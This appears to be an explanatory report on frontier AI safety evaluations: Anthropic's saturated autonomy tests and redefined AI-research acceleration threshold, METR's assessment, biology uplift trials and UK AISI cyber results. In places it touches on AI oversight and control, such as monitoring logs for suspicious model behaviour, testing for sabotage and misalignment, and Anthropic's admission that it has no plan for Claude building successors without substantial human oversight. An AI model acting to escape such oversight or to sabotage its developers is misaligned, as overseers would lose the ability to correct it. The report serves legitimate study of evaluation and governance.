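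A model's failure on a test for dangerous abilities is evidence of safety only if the testers got its best performance. The first version of the policy had specific rules for this, such as using 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities and keeping a sixfold buffer before the threshold. Anthropic replaced both with general requirements in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

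### Claude Opus 4.6 passes the tests

In the automated tests, a model does AI research tasks that a program can score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the document on tests and risks published with the model, lists six of these tests: optimizing kernels, forecasting time series, training a language model, writing a novel compiler and completing two reinforcement learning tasks. Most of the autonomy tests were already saturated when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

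In the kernel test, a model speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip, and its score is how many times faster the program becomes. Anthropic set the cut-off at a 100-fold speed-up and equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of an expert's work. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of the model's results, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 190 with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts, and 427 with an experimental one. The experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's score, so a model that scored 50 with the standard scaffold might also have passed the cut-off with the experimental one.

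Once Opus 4.6 passed, the test could no longer show that the model fell short of a junior researcher. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the system card's conclusion that most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". Passing didn't show that the model could replace a junior researcher, though, because someone else had chosen the program to speed up and the way to measure success, and a researcher has to make both choices.

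Anthropic decided anyway that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. According to METR, it relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members, who answered that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's review of the system card, reports that Anthropic did think the model might come close to doing a junior engineer's job with enough scaffolding. Because it had judged the model to be below the threshold, Anthropic released it with the existing ASL-3 protections. The saturated scores led Anthropic to promise a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, but not to add the other ASL-4 safeguards.

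Even if all sixteen people surveyed said no, as many as 17% of the company's researchers could have said yes (the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/16)). A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if the staff shared a mistaken view of the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the survey's size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected to the inference drawn from the survey, because AI could speed up research a lot well before it could fully automate anyone's job.

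Productivity surveys can overstate how much AI helps. The LessWrong user wunan reproduces a comment on an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of the model reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3. A reply points to earlier METR research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. Reported speed can also rise by more than the value of the work, because people do more minor jobs when AI makes them quick.

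### A new definition of the threshold

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in only two situations. One is when it is clearly ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably dangerous model. The other is when every competitor that will soon build one has shown strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It would also "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

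The new policy also redefined the AI-research threshold. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic can meet it in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate.
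- The normal rate is the faster of two figures: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has actually seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, rather than more staff or more computing power.
- The trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

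Anthropic gives an example of doubled progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. In a year of doubled progress, it would grow 9-fold twice, or 81-fold in total.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is no longer met if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress dry up, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The new definition has no ceiling for models to hit, but it requires a scale on which twice the progress has a definite meaning, and no existing index of capability clearly provides one.

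### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration from inside Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

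In the assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measurement | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
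| The same data under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The policy's threshold is 2, in the middle of these ranges, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The policy requires a comparison with progress before AI contributed significantly to research, so if AI was already helping by 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the true acceleration is larger than 1.9.

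The index also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace, since other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. The redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not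 have settled the question.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version of the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text. Cotra also argues that doubling progress requires speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two, and Anthropic's own example illustrates this. If computing power still grows 3-fold in a year, an 81-fold rise in effective compute requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

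Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires labour to speed up by 3², or 9 times. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, raised to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The required speed-up depends heavily on the weight given to labour, falling to about 5 times if that weight is 70% and rising to nearly 40 if it is 30%.

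METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which described an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

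### The statement of 10 November

Anthropic announced its decision in its filing for a public share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and its expectations of future models, not on the performance of current ones.

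A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's pace. Acting on expectations also makes sense here. By the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old, so a rule that waits for the trend comes too late to govern that research. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become or when, and it had redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment.

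Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its plans at this level are to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by models
- test its models systematically for misalignment
- make its own search for weaknesses in its safeguards more effective than the outside participants in its bug-bounty programme
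- publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one outside party

The recommendations for the whole industry go much further. They include security against attackers backed by the most capable states, and controls strict enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

It is also unclear how one of the firmer duties applies. Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the AI-research threshold. The commitments to delay that depend on competitors use the same term. But in November Anthropic found that its pace had met the threshold, without finding that any particular model had, and the definition doesn't cover that case. Anthropic said it was still evaluating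 the implications.

Anthropic acknowledged in the 2 November filing that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese site DoNews. The company was considering changing its policy to preserve that oversight.

### Running out of upper limits

Other developers and evaluators are also short of tests that models fail. In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, suggested that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

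Part of the difficulty is cost. A new test needs tasks that models fail, and the testers have to time people on the same tasks to interpret the failures. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. At about $300 an hour, that could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. In 2024 many academics were shocked that GPQA had cost around $100,000.

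If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, tasks of the same relative difficulty will have to be ten times as long a year later. The same exercise would then take 32,000 hours and cost about $10 million. Hiring more people would not make it faster, because each person needs eight working weeks to finish a 320-hour task. In that time, the models' horizon would grow by more than 40%.

Evaluators can save money by estimating how long a task would take people instead of timing them, though estimates for long tasks are often several times too high or too low. They can also give models unsolved math problems, which need no human timings. Each problem can be used only once, because its solution may end up in training data, but testers can give a new batch to several models on the same day. These problems have weak construct validity as a test of AI research, because a model could be excellent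 at proving theorems and still poor at choosing research directions, or the reverse. Neither a pass nor a fail is therefore strong evidence about a model's ability to do AI research as a whole.

Trials with real users measure the effect on actual work, but they take months and participants are no longer willing to work without AI. In its February progress report, METR described how its trials with software developers had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, and others held back the work they expected AI to speed up most. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving those tasks out makes AI look less useful than it is, which is a dangerous error in a study meant to rule out rapid acceleration.

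A company's own records never saturate, and they cover the work that the threshold is about. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents such data alongside benchmarks like CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Models scored about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 and saturated it 15 months later. Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers were each shipping 8 times as much code as before. But it is hard to infer progress from the amount of code. A commenter on an analysis by Kwa points out that if half of an engineer's work is not coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that other work, even instant coding could at most double output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now spend much less effort per line on the other work, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

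Outside assessors can combine all these kinds of evidence. METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far, and it got closer to the question than any benchmark had. But it took eleven weeks at one company, Anthropic could remove evidence from the published version, and the result was a range from 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would at least give legislators the evidence the public lacks.

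All four approaches help only as long as models lack the dangerous ability. The METR researcher's essay also points out that once a model has the ability, a correct measurement will show it. With better tests, a developer would then know more reliably that it needs safeguards, but it would not have more time to build them.

### Fixed cut-offs or judgment

Under a strict rule, Opus 4.6 would have counted as an ASL-4 model as soon as it passed the 100-fold mark on kernels and the cut-offs on similar tests. That would probably have been a false alarm. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's process is breaking down and not on track to get Opus 5 right, agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. Fixed tests can also miss a danger that nobody thought to include. Anthropic cited both problems when it dropped prespecified tests in October 2024, and added that its best tests changed too often for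 its board to approve them in advance.

Google has also moved to an overall judgment. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, it looked for a significant acceleration of its research from end to end and found none. A model can saturate a kernel test by getting good at one component of research, but that isn't enough to meet this criterion. However, Google decides what counts as significant, so it can find no significant acceleration year after year as more components become automated.

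The same freedom is the main argument against letting Anthropic judge itself. Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing models, and it both writes the threshold and decides when it has been crossed. The July revision took effect one week before the date that the August risk report covered. Anthropic's reason for the change is sensible, and nothing public suggests that the change altered the result, but a fixed number would have prevented the suspicion. The gap between the public and private August reports is more troubling, because readers of the public one could not have known how close the decision was. To its credit, Anthropic had declared the threshold met by November without waiting for conclusive evidence. But it did so in a securities filing, and a company can be sued for omitting a material risk from one.

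The policy does provide some outside checks. External reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, must approve the reviewers and can request further reviews. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, though not confidential information. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only if their case rests largely on other developers' models being just as risky.

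## Biology tests on which models beat experts, and the laboratory trial that followed

Nine months before Claude Opus 4.6 passed Anthropic's tests for automated AI research, the company had the same problem with its biology tests. By spring 2025, the best models were outscoring virologists on questions about laboratory work. Anthropic released a model with stricter safeguards against biological misuse in May, and OpenAI did the same in July, although neither had shown that its model was dangerous. In a trial that summer, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with AI help. The help did not significantly change how many finished the main tasks.

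### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity group SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, explain that the questions are meant to be practically relevant and impossible to answer from a web search. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work. An answer is marked correct only if it selects every true statement from a list and no false ones.

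For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from their own sub-areas and let them use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

The scoring rule exaggerates the difference between o3 and the experts. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would get all five right on 22% of questions, and someone who judged 85% correctly would do so on 44%. On those assumptions, o3 doubled the experts' score by judging 11 percentage points more of the statements correctly.

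Scores have since risen further. TakeOverBench's web page *Biological weapons development*, which tracks the test, lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. If Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both answered all 279 questions, Claude's lead is only about one standard error. Developers were still using the test in November 2026, when the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranked a model called Beam among the best on the 107 questions without images. Experts score 21.1% on those questions.

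Anthropic called the test saturated in May 2025 because even its previous model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, because the best score was only 43.8% and errors in the answer key could hardly account for the other 56.2%. They are right if the purpose of the test is to measure progress. But Anthropic was using the test to rule out danger, with a cut-off of 22.1%, and every model it tested already scored above that.

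### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Its policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below it.

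The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people working with and without AI help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Such trials were rare, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, credits only Anthropic with one.

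| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial, score relative to the control group | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% indicates it | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | The same | 63.5% | 72% |
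| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was just below the lower cut-off. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, which is above it, and Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points either way on the control average. The upper cut-off was five times the control average, which Ho and Berg point out is 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached it.

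The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would have stopped many people. Every participant in the planning trial also hit a critical failure. The VCT score can't have decided the matter, because Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 3.7 with ordinary safeguards even though it had also beaten the experts.

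Anthropic had decided to add the protections before it had these results. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on weapons-related tasks, and that after its launch the company chose to protect its next top model whether or not the tests required it. Anthropic wanted to be ready early and expected to need practice. It therefore based the timing on the trend across models, and Opus 4's scores gave it no reason to change that timing.

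The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them, and introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of Opus 4. The classifiers use some extra computing power and occasionally block legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

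Ho and Berg did not think the existing tests showed that models could help amateurs make weapons. But they judged Anthropic's decision "largely justified" because the tests could not rule this out.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. On 17 July, OpenAI applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

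| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Average of 40% | Above it, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | Median expert at 42% | Below it, but the best of the models tested |
| Questions on tacit knowledge | Strong PhD-level expert at 63%; experts' consensus at 80% | Between the two |
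| 10 questions needing a thorough literature search | None given; o3 averaged 1.5 correct | 4 correct |

Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, had beaten the human average on the first of these tests. Results on the second show that contamination can change whether a model passes a cut-off. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with web browsing scored 43%, just above the median expert. After the company did more to stop models from finding the answers online, o3 scored below the median expert.

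No single score accounts for the rating. OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several improvements, each minor alone, could together raise a model to that level. Seven outside experts, who each spent three to five hours with the model, thought it could help users a great deal, particularly graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found incorrect details that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

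*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. But the cumulative argument doesn't explain why July was the right moment, because it would also have applied to the previous model and the next one.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Only small or short studies had tested whether a novice with AI help could do physical laboratory work. Anthropic had reported one, and OpenAI had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the role of AI in laboratory settings. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with Los Alamos staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*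 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience. They all had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to two groups. Both groups could search the web, and one group, of 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions, with equipment and materials but no protocols. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group they belonged to.

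The trial's five tasks stood in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants tried to produce a safe substitute virus that can't replicate by itself. Hong and colleagues specified in advance that the main result would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

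| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI considerably reducing participants' chances of success or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. With rates this low, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%. For an 80% chance, they would have needed roughly 630 people, four times as many as took part.

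The secondary results mostly favour AI. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded against 62.5% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

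Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think the models helped less, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, but neither uploading images nor using AI more predicted success in cell culture.

The result surprised most people who had made a forecast. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results were known. Their median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest from the actual result, forecasting 30% and 40%. Learning the result barely changed respondents' views of the wider danger. The median probability of a large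 human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered a second survey did not change their estimate.

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a set of biology benchmarks that included VCT. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports the same contrast between digital and physical work and describes the laboratory evidence as mixed.

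### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The obvious explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill in handling equipment and cells that novices can't learn from text. If that is why they failed, better models would not help much, but if the models gave bad advice, the trial's result would soon be out of date.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, searched the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for an explanation. They concentrated on the DNA task, which began with choosing the right materials from a supplied set. A model should be able to help with this step because it needs no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had the right materials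 and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

That raises the success rate for the manual part from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who choose correctly may also be better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials could find a larger effect.

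Active Site intends to repeat the trial. After learning the first result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repetition and 11% in 2030. They gave those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis.

### What a test and a trial cost

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR estimates that VCT cost $0.4 million, or about $1,400 per question, and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. A developer can give an existing test to each new model at little extra cost. But METR notes that models beat the experts on most biology tests within months, so a developer that needs tests on which experts still outscore models has to keep buying new ones. This brings the yearly cost of tests closer to that of laboratory trials.

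The larger difference is time. Four people worked on the trial for over a year. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the results were published on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and participants got one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, only four days before the end.

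METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside the tests that companies already give to every model. Each trial would show how far test scores carry over to the laboratory, and developers could use the result to interpret scores until the next trial. METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money. Once a trial has its participants, adding another model is fairly simple.

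### Were the safeguards too early?

In hindsight, there is a good case that the scores overstated the danger. The trial tested Anthropic's decision almost directly, because Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use. Anthropic had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as an acceptable risk, and the upper limit of the trial's estimates was 2.62. Taken at face value, that result would have let Anthropic rule out the need for ASL-3 in May 2025.

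Taking the trial's result at face value would be risky. The trial measured an average over novices, but an attack needs only one capable and persistent person. Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at assembling DNA and success at producing the virus had been unrelated, only 2 to 3% of each group would have managed both, but at least 5.2% and 6.6% did. Eight weeks is also short compared with the time a determined attacker might spend. On the other hand, participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed.

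The companies also couldn't have waited for the result. Building reliable classifiers takes months, so a developer that starts only when a trial finds a danger will have to leave its model unprotected in the meantime or withdraw it. METR, which helped run the trial, concludes that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The drawbacks of acting early were modest in this case, and Anthropic could reverse its decision. Neither company had claimed that its model was dangerous, so a trial that found no large effect doesn't contradict them. Both decisions were reasonable on the evidence available in mid-2025, even though the safeguards probably came before novices could have gained much from the models.

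But this kind of precaution could continue indefinitely. By the time any trial's results are published, newer models have overtaken the ones it tested, so a company can always set aside a reassuring result, and Anthropic was still applying ASL-3 protections when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. To avoid this, companies would have to state beforehand which results would make them tighten or relax their safeguards. They could start from Parry and colleagues' survey, in which the median forecaster estimated that the risk of a large outbreak would be 0.7%, about twice the original estimate, if a repeat trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

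METR's proposed schedule also works only for models that stay under their developer's control. If a trial finds a danger six months after release, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded. For models with downloadable weights, the evidence would have to come before release.

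## The UK AI Security Institute's measurements and its budget

Anthropic and OpenAI ran or commissioned most of the tests behind their own safety decisions, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests their models for a government. AISI began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it reports to ministers. It tests models before and after release, using access that companies give voluntarily. It can warn a company or a minister about a model but cannot block it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI as helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use their systems.

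### Two years of results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of how results had changed over time. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 but does not name them.

| Test | Earlier result | Best result in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | No successes | First successes |
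| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts in 2022 | 60% above them |
| Troubleshooting laboratory experiments | Below experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above them |

AISI used METR's time-horizon method to estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every eight months. It called this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress could have been faster.

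The last two rows give scores relative to the experts' scores. Experts averaged 38% on the biology questions, so a model 60% above them scored about 61%. On troubleshooting they averaged 44%, and the best model must have scored about 83%. A perfect troubleshooting score would be 127% above the experts' average, so this trend line must flatten. By 2025 the questions no longer worked as rule-out tests, because every frontier model AISI tested could beat the experts at troubleshooting.

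AISI also ran an uplift trial in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI help as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, unlike those doing cell culture in Active Site's trial. People who consult a model often may be trying harder, so AISI's correlation is weak evidence that the advice helped.

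AISI acknowledges in the report's appendix that it may be underestimating what models can do. It often could not fine-tune them, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build the best scaffold for the task. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic scaffold needed.

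### From single tasks to simulated networks

The eight-month doubling time was out of date within weeks. In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI published that figure in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but by then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded even this faster trend. Leaving out any single earlier model moves the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

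By then, models had nearly saturated AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, each of which tests a single skill such as reverse engineering. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI had kept that limit partly because of saturation. Without it, models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The limit lowered their success rates enough to make the calculation possible, but the resulting horizons apply to models working with far fewer resources than a real attacker might give them.

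Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, were a harder test. An agent has to find its way through a whole network, and a single attack can involve dozens of steps.

| Range | Target | First reported solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps, about 20 hours for a human expert | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
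| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial control systems | May 2026: a newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | December 2026: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, every completed attempt |

Counting completed steps shows how far models get on a cyber range, even before any model finishes it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A pass rate alone would have put Opus 4.6 at zero, even though it completed half the steps on average.

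Both early ranges lacked active defenders, and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

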